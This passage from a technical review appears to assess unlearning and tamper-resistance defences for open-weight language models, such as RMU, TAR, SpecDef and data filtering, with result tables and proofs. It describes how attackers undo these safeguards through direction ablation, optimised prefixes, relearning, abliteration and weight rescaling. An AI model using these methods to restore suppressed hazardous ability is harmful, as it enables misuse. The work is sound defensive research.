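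RMU had also seemed to resist jailbreak prompts found by gradient search. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, traced this to the forget loss. If every hazardous token produces nearly the same activation, changing the prompt hardly affects the later layers, so the gradient is close to zero. This is an example of the obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues found in image classifiers. When Łucki and colleagues adapted the search to RMU, they found prefixes that raised accuracy to 53.9% without changing the model.

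### Recovery without teaching the answers

Łucki and colleagues compared RMU with two other ways of protecting Zephyr-7B. One was negative preference optimisation (NPO), an unlearning method that trains the model to make hazardous answers less likely. The other was ordinary refusal training on the same subjects, which few people expect to remove knowledge. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions.

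| Recovery method | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Training on 5 hazardous texts | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Training on 10 texts from the retain set | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Removing a direction at each layer | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Adding an optimised prefix | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Deleting a small share of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |

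Every method recovered more of the suppressed ability after RMU than after refusal training. NPO resisted recovery better, but part of its advantage may come from general damage to the model, since it lowered the MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%.

The retain set contains none of the hazardous material, so those ten texts could not have taught the model the answers. All three models recovered fully with 1,000 texts from the set. Łucki and colleagues deleted only 0.9% of the RMU model's weights, and deleting weights cannot add knowledge either.

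*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) also found that training on unrelated data almost completely restored performance after RMU and another unlearning method. Even without access to the weights, rewording a question or putting five example questions before it could increase accuracy more than tenfold.

These scores don't show how much practical help an attacker would get. Łucki and colleagues counted whichever of the four options the model gave the highest probability as its answer, even if the model would have written nonsense when asked to answer freely. Their prefixes sometimes restored fluent conversation, but the answers were then often wrong and overconfident. The prefixes that restored the most accuracy did not always restore fluency.

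### Testing on facts the attacker never sees

Training on hazardous text can restore knowledge or simply teach it again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to separate the two. They begin with a strict definition of removal. Take a question such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If the true answer had been different, the weights after successful unlearning should not be predictably different. In symbols, with $Y$ the answer, $\theta$ the original weights and $U$ the unlearning procedure,

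$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can compute this for a large model, so the test estimates it with a set of facts that do not help anyone guess one another:

1. The researchers split the facts at random into a training part $T$ and a test part $V$.
2. They make the model unlearn all of them.
3. They retrain the model on $T$ alone.
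4. They measure its accuracy on $V$.

Learning the dates in $T$ should not reveal the dates in $V$. If accuracy on $V$ returns, the model must have kept those facts, and retraining on $T$ must have removed whatever was blocking both parts. The measure is

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}.$$

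The original model gets the same retraining, so practice with the question format does not count as recovery.

Deeb and Roger applied the test mainly to Llama-3-8B, using RMU and two other unlearning methods. One, gradient difference, trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely while training normally on other text. The other trains it on wrong answers. The facts came from dates of twentieth-century events, groups of MMLU subjects, and WMDP questions filtered to remove overlap. Every method had a recovery rate of at least 88% on all three sets of facts. RMU still hid the dates rather than removing them, even at settings strong enough to badly damage the model's other knowledge.

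A recovery rate of 88% overstates how much knowledge survived, because guessing also earns points. If the original model scores 65% after retraining, a rate of 88% corresponds to an accuracy of about 57%. Guessing alone would give 25%, so the unlearned model has recovered about four-fifths of the original's advantage over guessing. A model that had lost every fact would still have a recovery rate of 38%.

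The results differed for invented facts. Deeb and Roger taught a model random birthdays for made-up people and then made it forget them. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods stayed below 35%, little more than guessing would produce. An early version of this test seemed to show recovery, but it had given some people two different birthdays. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* describes the correction. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in a short final round of training are easier to remove than facts learned during the main training.

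### Relearning from public text

An attacker may not have any of the unlearned facts to train on, so Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, trained unlearned models on general public information instead. They took 15 WMDP questions, generated background paragraphs from related public articles, and checked that none directly answered a test question. After training the models on these paragraphs, they asked 70 questions without the multiple-choice options, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10.

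The original Zephyr-7B scored 5.92. Unlearning by gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely, reduced this to 1.27, and the public paragraphs then raised it to 6.2. Four other methods reduced the score to between 1.06 and 2.19, and the paragraphs raised it to between 4.97 and 6.14. Some models ended slightly above the original, so the paragraphs may have done more than restore lost knowledge, for instance by making the model more willing to answer.

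Hu and colleagues obtained clearer evidence from a Harry Potter novel. They trained a model to memorise an excerpt, applied unlearning to the excerpt, and then trained the model on general facts about the characters. They scored how closely its continuations matched the original passages, with 1 meaning a perfect match. When the unlearning method was gradient ascent, the score was 0.84 before unlearning, 0.19 after it and 0.78 after training on the facts. With NPO, another unlearning method, the score rose from 0.03 after unlearning to 0.72 after training on the facts. The facts contained none of the book's wording, so the recovered words must have come from the model's weights.

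A simpler experiment suggests how this works. The researchers trained a model on lists of names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared together, then made it forget the pair. Retraining on lists that ended at "Anthony" brought back "Mark", which the new lists never included. The pair returned in every test if it had appeared seven times in the original training, in 23% of tests if three times, and never if only once. Unlearning had made each name unlikely but left the link between them, and pairs with stronger links were easier to revive. Retraining on gibberish revived the pair only 9% of the time, so the retraining data usually had to be related to what the attacker wanted.

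In this study, relearning after RMU easily restored the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions but not its ability to complete sentences. Relearning worked much better when the attacker knew which layer RMU had altered.

### Unlearning in layers

In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) suspected that ordinary unlearning adds one mechanism that suppresses all the unwanted knowledge, so retraining on any part of that knowledge would disable the mechanism for all of it. Layered Unlearning tries to create several such mechanisms. It divides the facts into groups A, B and C, then trains the model to forget A while keeping B and C, then to forget A and B while keeping C, and finally to forget all three. An attacker who relearns C should then disable only the last mechanism, leaving A suppressed by the first two.

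Qian and colleagues tested the method on Zephyr-7B by retraining on one group and measuring WMDP accuracy on another. With RMU, layering protected the groups forgotten early. After retraining on C with multiple-choice questions, accuracy on A was 26%, compared with 43% for ordinary RMU. Layering did not protect C from retraining on A, which left accuracy on C at 50%, compared with 45% for ordinary RMU.

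When the retraining used ordinary text about the subject instead of multiple-choice questions, accuracy on A after retraining on C rose to 36%, compared with 50% for ordinary RMU. Across all six combinations of one training group and one test group, layering lowers average recovered accuracy from 42.5% to 38.5% against the multiple-choice attack, but only from 47.3% to 46.5% against the text attack. Layering therefore helps mainly if the developer can put the most dangerous facts in the first group and the attacker does not have them.

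Layering helped more evenly across the two attacks when used with SimNPO, a simplified relative of NPO. By the same average, layering lowered recovered accuracy from about 51% to 42% against both. Qian and colleagues ran all the attacks themselves. They note that the method needs careful tuning at each stage and becomes harder to use with many groups.

### Changing the minor components

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer a geometric explanation for why unlearning is easy to reverse. They divided a model's activations on the unwanted text into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. Unlearning mostly changed the few dominant components that account for most of the variation, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. Changes along the minor components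 were smaller but survived retraining better.

Under a simplified model of training, they derive the share of a change that retraining reverses along component $k$:

$$\text{recovered share} \approx 1 - e^{-a\,\sigma_k^2\,t},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along the component, $t$ is the number of retraining steps and $a$ is a constant. If retraining has reversed 95% of the change along a dominant component, it has reversed only about 3% along a component with a hundredth of the variance. Reaching 95% there would take 100 times as many steps.

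Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the average activation and the dominant components before calculating the unlearning loss, so that training has to change the remaining components. They combined it with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which makes MLP outputs on unwanted text perpendicular to their original values, much as circuit breakers do with the residual stream. They also tested Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), an earlier technique that removes dominant components from the gradients used to update the weights. For the attack, they followed Deeb and Roger, retraining on 80% of the facts and testing on the other 20%. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on held-out WMDP questions.

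| Method | Cybersecurity, after unlearning | After attack | Biology, after unlearning | After attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | | 64.0% | |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 28.0% | 48.7% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

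MCU alone made little difference to these scores. Most of the effect came from CIR, which Xiao and colleagues did not invent, so their result is also an independent test of that technique. Adding MCU to CIR brought recovered accuracy on biology close to chance, and the model's MMLU score fell only from 65.1% to 64.5%.

The paper emphasises the gap between accuracy before and after the attack, which MCU narrowed from 17.0 to 5.7 percentage points on cybersecurity. About half of that improvement arose because the model with MCU scored higher before the attack. Accuracy after the attack is a fairer measure, and MCU lowered it from 37.2% to 31.6%.

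Excluding random directions instead of the dominant ones gave a recovered accuracy of 37.6% on cybersecurity, no better than with CIR alone, which further supports the geometric explanation. The number of excluded components also matters. On biology, excluding only two gave a recovered accuracy of 36.7%, worse than leaving MCU out, while excluding between four and 32 gave 24% to 26%. Xiao and colleagues ran these attacks on their own method and left jailbreaks of the unlearned models to future work.

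### Hidden, or quick to rebuild?

Fast relearning does not by itself show that the knowledge was still there. A model with general knowledge of virology might learn a specialised technique from a few examples even if its training had never covered that technique. Deeb and Roger point out that the number of steps needed to relearn something lacks a reliable baseline for comparison. A natural baseline would be a model that never learned the material, such as one whose developers filtered it out of the training data.

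Ablation avoids this problem because it involves no training. Łucki and colleagues removed directions from the RMU model, and its biology score returned in full. The model could not have learned anything in the process, so it must already have had what it needed to answer the questions. This is very strong evidence that RMU hid the model's biology ability rather than removing it.

Recovery through unrelated text is slightly weaker evidence that the ability was hidden. The text cannot have taught the answers, but RMU disrupts biology knowledge quite broadly, and retraining might restore enough general knowledge for the model to work out some answers. Deeb and Roger filtered WMDP for their own test partly because some of its questions test skills or draw on the same information as other questions. An attacker would not care whether the model remembered an answer or worked it out.

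The held-out facts are meant to exclude such reasoning, but it is easier to exclude for invented birthdays than for history, because a model that remembers a war and its leaders can estimate when a battle took place. Two of the three methods seemed to remove the birthdays, so reasoning may explain part of the 88% for real facts. However, RMU failed on the birthdays too, and nobody can work out the exact wording of a novel from facts about its characters. Hidden knowledge therefore better explains most of the recovery, though the share due to reasoning is uncertain.

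The held-out test does not work for abilities, such as writing code or solving problems in a laboratory, because practising one part of a skill improves the others. Ablation can still show that an ability is present, but if it does not, the ability may be gone or hidden in another way.

The newer methods are harder to judge for a related reason. Deeb and Roger warn that their test could miss knowledge if each fact were hidden separately, because retraining on some facts would then not expose the rest. Layered Unlearning deliberately builds a different mechanism for each group of facts. MCU moves the changes into components that Xiao and colleagues say hold information specific to individual examples. We would expect low scores after the attack whether these methods removed the facts or hid them one by one. An attack that does not depend on facts sharing a mechanism would be more informative.

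Whether ablation hides knowledge or removes it matters most for hosted models, because a prompt may bring out hidden knowledge but cannot retrain the model to rebuild a missing ability. Anyone who has the weights can do that training, so for a downloadable model the more important question is how hard the ability is to recover.

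## Can recovery be made slow, by training or by proof?

Once a developer releases a model's weights, the attacker decides what to train the model on and for how long. Developers who want tamper resistance therefore try to make recovery slow. Most do this by training the model in a special way before release. A few researchers have instead looked for a proof that recovery must take at least a certain number of steps.

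### Training against a simulated attacker

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a method from 2025, brings the attack into the defender's own training. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, explain how it works. In each round, the developer copies the current model, fine-tunes the copy on harmful examples for a few steps, and measures how far the copy now prefers harmful replies to refusals. The developer then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would have achieved less:

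$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[L_{\text{harm}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\right] + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the released weights and $\text{attack}(\theta)$ for the weights after a simulated attack. $L_{\text{harm}}$ is high when the attacked model prefers harmful replies, and $L_{\text{retain}}$ penalises changes to the model's behaviour and activations on harmless text.

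The design resembles the adversarial training that survived the tests on image classifiers. But an attacker on a classifier could change each pixel only slightly, so the simulated attack could cover most of what a real one might do, whereas someone who holds the weights has no such limit. When Kuo and colleagues trained their own TAR models, the simulated attacks lasted 4 to 16 steps.

RepNoise (2024) trains the model so that its activations on harmful replies look like random noise, which is meant to leave fine-tuning nothing useful to build on. SEAM allows harmful fine-tuning but makes it ruin the model. It trains the weights until the gradient for harmful text points away from the gradient for harmless text, so a step that improves harmful replies makes the model worse at everything else.

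*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys fifteen defences of these kinds and finds that each relies on narrow assumptions about the attacker. Some protect the model only against small changes to its weights or activations, others only against a short simulated attack. Once training moves the weights outside the range a defence covers, nothing keeps the protection in place.

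### What outside testers found

Qi, Wei and colleagues tested TAR and RepNoise in 2025. They overturned the original conclusions, Zloczower and colleagues report, by changing ordinary details of the attack, such as the random seed, learning-rate schedule, prompt format or training data. An attacker who didn't know the model had a defence could make such changes by accident.

Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker keeps training. They applied six other defences to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and attacked each defended model at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. Each run took 3,375 steps on 9,000 harmful examples. A judge model scored how useful the replies were to someone making a harmful request, from 0 to 1. The score rose in all 72 runs, by 0.372 on average. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between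 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

The 72 out of 72 result is less decisive than it sounds, because the smallest rise was only 0.022. The VAA defence kept Zephyr-7B's harmfulness score at or below 0.069 throughout, but the defended model scored 42.5% on general tests before the attack, compared with 66.4% for the undefended version. On Qwen3-8B with VAA, the harmfulness score rose to 0.241 while general accuracy fell from 45.5% to 25.5%, so the attacker ended up with a poor model. Each run used a single seed.

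Kuo and colleagues attacked TAR and SEAM without fine-tuning. If a model already has harmful knowledge, an attacker may only need to remove its refusals, and abliteration can do this by editing the weights to project out the refusal direction. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests from BeaverTails, a public collection. The last column gives MMLU accuracy before any attack.

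| Defence | Success without an attack | Success after abliteration | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 85% | 68.0% |
| SEAM | 2% | 73% | 63.0% |
| TAR | 5% | 26% | 47.4% |

The attack counted as successful on a request if any of 96 versions of the edit worked. With a single version, chosen beforehand on other requests, it still succeeded 58% of the time against SEAM but only 6% against TAR. TAR therefore resisted an attack that its training had not simulated, at least on these requests. On AdvBench, another collection of requests, trying all 96 versions succeeded against TAR 62% of the time. TAR also lowered the model's general-knowledge score by about 20 percentage points, although its developers might have tuned it better than outsiders did.

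Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning, which applies TAR's idea to abliteration by simulating the attack during training. On Gemma-3-1B, it lowered the attack's success rate from 93% to 49%. That is a real improvement, but a model that still complies with about half of harmful requests after abliteration is not safe to release on the basis of its refusals.

### Leaving the knowledge out

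All these methods start from a model that has already learned the hazardous material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead removed such material from the data used for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model acquires most of its knowledge. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject rather than just unblock knowledge it already has.

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, describe filtering training data as one of the more successful approaches. The filter used less than 1% as much compute as training, though it also discarded many harmless documents. Models trained on the filtered data reportedly resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning.

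Filtering seems to work best when it covers a whole scientific field. It works less well for narrow topics and for tendencies such as toxicity. It also doesn't block information the model receives later, so a filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a textbook or paper with the answer.

In the same August 2026 survey, Casper and colleagues assess tamper resistance in general. Developers often report that a defence withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but in studies up to 2025, outside testers have confirmed resistance to around several hundred training steps at best. One step usually processes several examples, so several hundred steps can mean a few thousand examples. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding good training data may be harder for an attacker, but nobody yet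 knows how much of an obstacle that is.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added a second defense to filtering. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed the 20% of the training text with the most medical content. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They measured resistance by the number of tokens of medical papers an attacker needed before the model predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table gives this number in millions.

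| Model size | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million parameters | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

The benefit grew with model size and reached a factor of 20, while RMU, applied after pretraining, barely helped at any size. The largest model predicted ordinary text almost as well as the unfiltered model, though it lost slightly more biology knowledge than it would have with filtering alone.

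The barrier is still low in absolute terms, since 2.09 million tokens are about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion used to pretrain the largest model. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on their two largest models, DETER had lost its advantage on medical questions over a finer filter, which removes individual tokens, by the end. They ran the attacks on their own method, and no outside group has tested its resistance yet. The trend with model size is promising, but frontier models are hundreds of times larger than those tested.

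### Letting the attack succeed and spoiling the result

A few recent defences accept that the attacker may remove refusals. In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich trains a model to give wrong answers once someone has abliterated it. The training simulates abliteration and teaches the altered model to write fluent answers with one false critical element, such as a temperature or quantity. Separate losses keep the unaltered model refusing and behaving normally.

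Russinovich showed that training can make a behaviour depend on the attack in this way. He trained Qwen3-14B to produce a harmless marker phrase under simulated abliteration. The trained model produced the phrase in 0.55% of replies before abliteration and 99.98% after it. When he trained without the simulation, the rates were 78.31% before and 0.14% after.

Seven of the eight models in the main test met the criteria Russinovich set in advance. After abliteration, between 51% and 90% of their answers to hazardous requests contained a fatal flaw, according to a judge model. That was 27 to 84 percentage points more than for undefended models. Nothing in the answers shows which ones are wrong, so an attacker who acts on them risks wasting time and materials.

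An attacker can respond by sampling many answers and keeping whatever most of them agree on. With 64 samples from Qwen3-14B, this gave a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the prompts. If the attacker could also check whether each element was correct, the share rose to 41.7%. The share was considerably higher for some of the other models. The defence doesn't help if a clean copy of the model is already public, or against a jailbreak that leaves the weights unchanged. A wrong answer can also injure people if it gives a faulty procedure that uses dangerous materials.

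*Bait-and-Recover* (2026) describes a different deception, aimed at the attacker's measurements. The defence adds a disturbance to the activations at one layer and cancels most of it at the next. An attacker who reads the disturbed layer calculates the wrong refusal direction, but the model's output hardly changes. The researchers tested the defence with Heretic, a popular abliteration tool that searches for the edit that leaves the fewest refusals. On average across four models, the lowest refusal rate Heretic could reach without greatly changing the model's other behaviour rose from 16.25% to 71.75%. Those searches used Heretic's default settings, and an attacker who knew about the bait could try to estimate the direction another way.

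### Making the loss too steep to descend

None of these methods comes with a proof. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) looked for one, and began by measuring how long earlier defences last. They fine-tuned protected models until accuracy on the WMDP biology questions passed 60% or training reached 510 steps. They repeated this at five learning rates, which set how far each step moves the weights.

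| Defence | Steps at the second-highest learning rate | Steps at the highest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 10 |
| Circuit breakers | 23 | 23 |
| RMU | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 30 | 33 |
| NPO | 40 | 46 |
| TAR | 66 | 66 |
| *Deep Ignorance*, strong filter | Not reached | 126 |

At the lowest learning rate, RMU, RepNoise, NPO and TAR all lasted the full 510 steps. A developer who tested only at that rate would have concluded that all four methods worked. Filtering lasted longest at both rates in the table, but the filtered model also had a different architecture and training history from the others. The table has no row for the unfiltered version of that model, so the 126 steps do not show how much the filter contributed.

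The defence that Rosati and colleagues propose, SpecDef, forces the attacker to use a tiny learning rate. Suppose that the loss depends on one weight $w$ as $\frac{1}{2}cw^2$, where $c$ is the curvature, a measure of how sharply the loss bends. A step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$w' = w - \eta c w = (1 - \eta c)\,w.$$

The weight moves towards the minimum only if $\eta$ is less than $2/c$. With a larger $\eta$, the weight overshoots by more each time, and training diverges. If the curvature $c$ is a million in one direction, the learning rate must stay below 0.000002. In another direction with a curvature of 1, the model would then need about 350,000 steps to get halfway to the minimum. Computers also store weights with limited precision, so very small updates can have no effect.

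To raise the curvature without changing the model's answers, SpecDef alters its singular values. Any weight matrix stretches its input by certain factors along certain perpendicular directions, and these factors are the singular values. One can write the matrix as $W = U\Sigma V^{\top}$, where $\Sigma$ holds the factors and $U$ and $V$ hold the directions. SpecDef multiplies the largest factors by a big number $\alpha$ to get $\tilde{\Sigma}$, then adds a layer $C$ that undoes the change:

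$$W' = U\tilde{\Sigma}V^{\top}, \qquad C = U\Sigma\tilde{\Sigma}^{-1}U^{\top}, \qquad CW' = U\Sigma V^{\top} = W.$$

A network with only two weights might multiply its input by 3 and then by 1. Changing the weights to 3,000 and 0.001 leaves the output at three times the input. But for an input of 1 and a squared loss, the curvature in the second weight is the square of the first weight, so it rises from 9 to 9 million.

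Rosati and colleagues prove that large singular values raise the curvature of deep networks too, by an amount that depends on how neighbouring layers line up. They tested this by altering five layers of Llama-3.1-8B. With the multiplier $\alpha$ at 10,000, attempts to relearn hazardous biology diverged at every learning rate, usually within about ten steps. The model's scores on general benchmarks changed by no more than one percentage point, even with $\alpha$ at a billion. Optimisers designed to cope with curvature also failed once $\alpha$ was large enough. If $\alpha$ is too small to make training diverge, the larger gradients may speed up relearning.

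SpecDef blocks legitimate fine-tuning as thoroughly as harmful fine-tuning, which removes one of the main reasons to download a model. Several of the same researchers followed up in July 2026 with *Distribution-Specific Curvature Control with Finite-Sample Guarantees for Open-Weight Safety*, which, as its title indicates, targets particular kinds of data. Its guarantees, like SpecDef's, depend on stated assumptions about the attack.

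### What it costs an informed attacker

The proofs for SpecDef assume an attacker who trains the released network as it stands. Someone who recognises the inserted layers can multiply them back into their neighbours. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a more general limit, which also covers versions that hide the change better. If $M$ is the largest singular value among $n$ layers, an attacker can reduce it to

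$$M^{1/k}$$

by adding at most $(k-1)n$ linear layers. The reason is that one stretch by a factor of a million has the same effect as three successive stretches by 100. The attacker's model grows in proportion to $k$, while the defender has to raise $M$ exponentially to keep up. To make the attacker use six layers instead of three, with each still stretching by 100, the defender would have to go from a million to a trillion.

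A second theorem extends this limit beyond SpecDef. If the training data are bounded and the other parts of the network are smooth enough, changing the weight matrices is the only way to raise the curvature without bound. Any defence that slows convergence this way is therefore open to the same attack.

To measure the extra resources an attacker would need, the researchers altered every layer of a 360-million-parameter model and then undid the change. The attacker's model had to become about 4 times larger with $\alpha$ at 100,000, 6 times larger at 1 million and 10 times larger at 10 million. With $\alpha$ at 10 million, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

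A good home computer can still run the attack on a model this small. For an open model with hundreds of billions of parameters, a tenfold increase would shut out many more people, though not a government or a large company. Rosati and colleagues conclude that such methods can prevent users from removing safeguards by accident and deter attackers with little skill or money, but cannot secure a model against a determined attacker.

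### Removing the information is not enough

SpecDef leaves the hazardous knowledge in place and obstructs its recovery. An alternative is to remove the knowledge, which by Deeb and Roger's definition means leaving zero mutual information between the weights and the facts. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) proved that even perfect removal does not guarantee slow recovery.

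Their proof uses a model with a single weight, $a$. The input $X$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the correct label $Y$ equals $X$. The model outputs $aX$, and the developer releases it with $a$ = 0.

1. The output is 0 for every input, so it carries no information about the label. No classifier that reads the output can do better than a guess.
2. The attacker fine-tunes on the squared loss, $\frac{1}{2}(aX - X)^2$. Since $X^2$ is always 1, this equals $\frac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$.
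3. At $a$ = 0 the gradient is $a - 1$ = −1. One step with a learning rate of 1 changes $a$ from 0 to 1.
4. The output is now $X$, the label is correct every time, and the loss is zero.

A guarantee based only on mutual information would have to cover this model, so it could not rule out recovery in one step. The example also fits a model whose developer filtered out all the harmful data, because the weight $a$ can start at 0 and stay there while other weights learn from safe data. Recovery is easy because the model's input already contains the answer, and only the connection to the output is missing. A language model that has learned a lot of general biology may be in a similar position, although the theorem does not show how often that happens.

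With a second weight, let the output be $abX$ and the loss $\frac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2$. The gradient is $(ab-1)b$ for $a$ and $(ab-1)a$ for $b$. If the developer releases the model with $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, one step again restores the task. If both weights are 0, both gradients are 0, and gradient descent can't restore the task until someone changes the weights slightly by hand. The two models recover differently even though neither reveals anything about the label.

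Information can also survive when the behaviour has almost vanished. Suppose a model's output is a single number that starts at 0, and training on one harmful example with label $Y$ moves it to $0.9Y$. Each safe example that follows pulls the output nine-tenths of the way back to 0. After three of them, the output is $0.0009Y$, which has hardly any effect on behaviour, but the label can still be read exactly from its sign. To restore the behaviour, an attacker must move the output further from there than from $0.9Y$. In experiments on Pythia-160M, a small language model, recovery likewise tended to be quicker when the target material came later in training.

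### The same model with different weights

The October paper's other argument concerns models that give identical answers but learn at different speeds. In the two-weight example, the settings (0, 1) and (0, 10) both output 0 for every input. With a learning rate of 0.001, one step changes $a$ to 0.001 in the first model and to 0.01 in the second. The product $ab$ therefore moves from 0 to 0.001 in the first and to about 0.1 in the second, which is 100 times as far.

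Transformers allow the same kind of change. An attention head compares two sets of vectors, queries and keys, by taking their dot products. Multiplying all the queries by a number and dividing all the keys by it leaves the model's output the same, but may make fine-tuning faster or slower. Rosati and colleagues tried this on the 6.9-billion-parameter *Deep Ignorance* models. They trained each version on WMDP biology questions for 293 updates and tested it on 100 held-out questions.

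| Version | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Updates until training accuracy first reached 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, slowed by rescaling | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, sped up by rescaling | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

Rescaling brought the filtered model level with the unfiltered one on the training questions. It also made the unfiltered model slower to recover than the filtered one, although its developers had removed nothing from its training data. Rescaling takes only a single pass over some of the weights, so the attacker needs almost no compute.

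The paper suggests on this basis that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance, but the evidence doesn't support that conclusion. The sped-up filtered model still scored six points below the unfiltered one on the held-out questions, which are the better measure of recovered knowledge. With 100 questions, that gap could be due to chance or to a real benefit of the filter. The researchers also never sped up the unfiltered model in the same way, and a fair comparison would use the fastest version of each.

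Each figure is an average or median of three runs that differed only in the order of the questions. All runs used the same short training budget and plain gradient descent. Attackers often use optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step for each weight separately and may respond differently to rescaling. The experiment still shows that a measured gap in recovery time can depend heavily on how the developer parameterised the model.

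A smaller experiment shows the same thing about unlearning. Rosati and colleagues trained BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to sort news articles into four categories, then removed two of the categories from its internal representations. The model needed about 252 steps to relearn them, while a pretrained copy that had never learned to sort the articles needed only 75. Unlearning seemed to protect the model better than never having learned the task. But in the one run where they tried rescaling, it cut the number of steps from 280 to 25.

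### What a certificate would have to bound

Let $\tau(\theta; A)$ be the number of updates that attack $A$ needs to bring the loss on a harmful task down to a chosen level $\varepsilon$, starting from the released weights $\theta$. A certificate of tamper resistance is a number $B$ for which someone has proved that

$$B \le \tau(\theta; A) \quad \text{for every attack } A \text{ in a stated set}.$$

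The most direct way to prove that recovery is slow would be to bound how much an attacker can lower the loss in one update. If the loss starts at $L_0$ and no update can lower it by more than $\Delta$, then reaching a target loss of $\varepsilon$ takes at least $(L_0 - \varepsilon)/\Delta$ updates. With a starting loss of 3, a target of 1 and a maximum decrease of 0.001 per update, that would be at least 2,000 updates. In the example with one weight, a single update could remove the whole loss, so this method would guarantee only one update.

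This is difficult because $\Delta$ must hold wherever the attack can take the weights, not only at the start. Rosati and colleagues list what a proof would have to control, including the size of the steps, how strongly the outputs respond to changes in the weights, and how that response changes during training, so measuring it once at release isn't enough. They also prove an upper bound, under certain conditions, on the number of steps an attack could need. This can expose a weak defence, but a certificate needs a lower bound.

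If an attacker can easily rescale the weights, the bound must also hold for the equivalent version of the model that trains fastest. SpecDef's guarantee does not, because an attacker can add layers that leave the model's answers unchanged and make training fast again. A guarantee about the attacker's total work would have to count the work of making such changes as well as the training updates that follow.

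The set of attacks a guarantee covers matters just as much. A lower bound on fine-tuning steps does not cover abliteration, which takes no training steps. The SpecDef paper excludes attackers with the resources to train a model from scratch. Some such exclusion is unavoidable, because nothing in the released weights can slow down someone who does not use them. An attacker can also start from another open model that has no safeguard, so the protection from even a perfect certificate depends on which other models are available to download.

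## What a claim that a mitigation works should contain

Anyone deciding whether to rely on a mitigation needs to know what its developers tested or proved. The usual starting point is still *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 guide in which Carlini and colleagues listed the errors they kept finding in tests of image defences. They warn against following their checklist mechanically, because a useless defence could satisfy every item and adversarial training, one of the strongest defences of the time, did not. This table adapts the main items to language models.

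| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| The attacker's goal, access and budget | Without them, no experiment could refute the claim |
| Attacks by someone who has the exact vector or weights | Outsiders can often obtain or recompute both |
| Attacks on the complete defended system | Attacks borrowed from an undefended copy are much weaker |
| Success at several levels of effort | A low rate may only mean that the attacker stopped early |
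| Attacks by people, including outsiders | People find attacks that programs miss, and developers overlook flaws in their own work |
| The judge's error rates | Errors in scoring can be larger than the effect of the defence |
| Performance on harmless tasks, and refusals | A model that does nothing is secure but useless |
| Code and the tested weights | Other teams need them to repeat the attacks or try new ones |

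### The attacker and the setting

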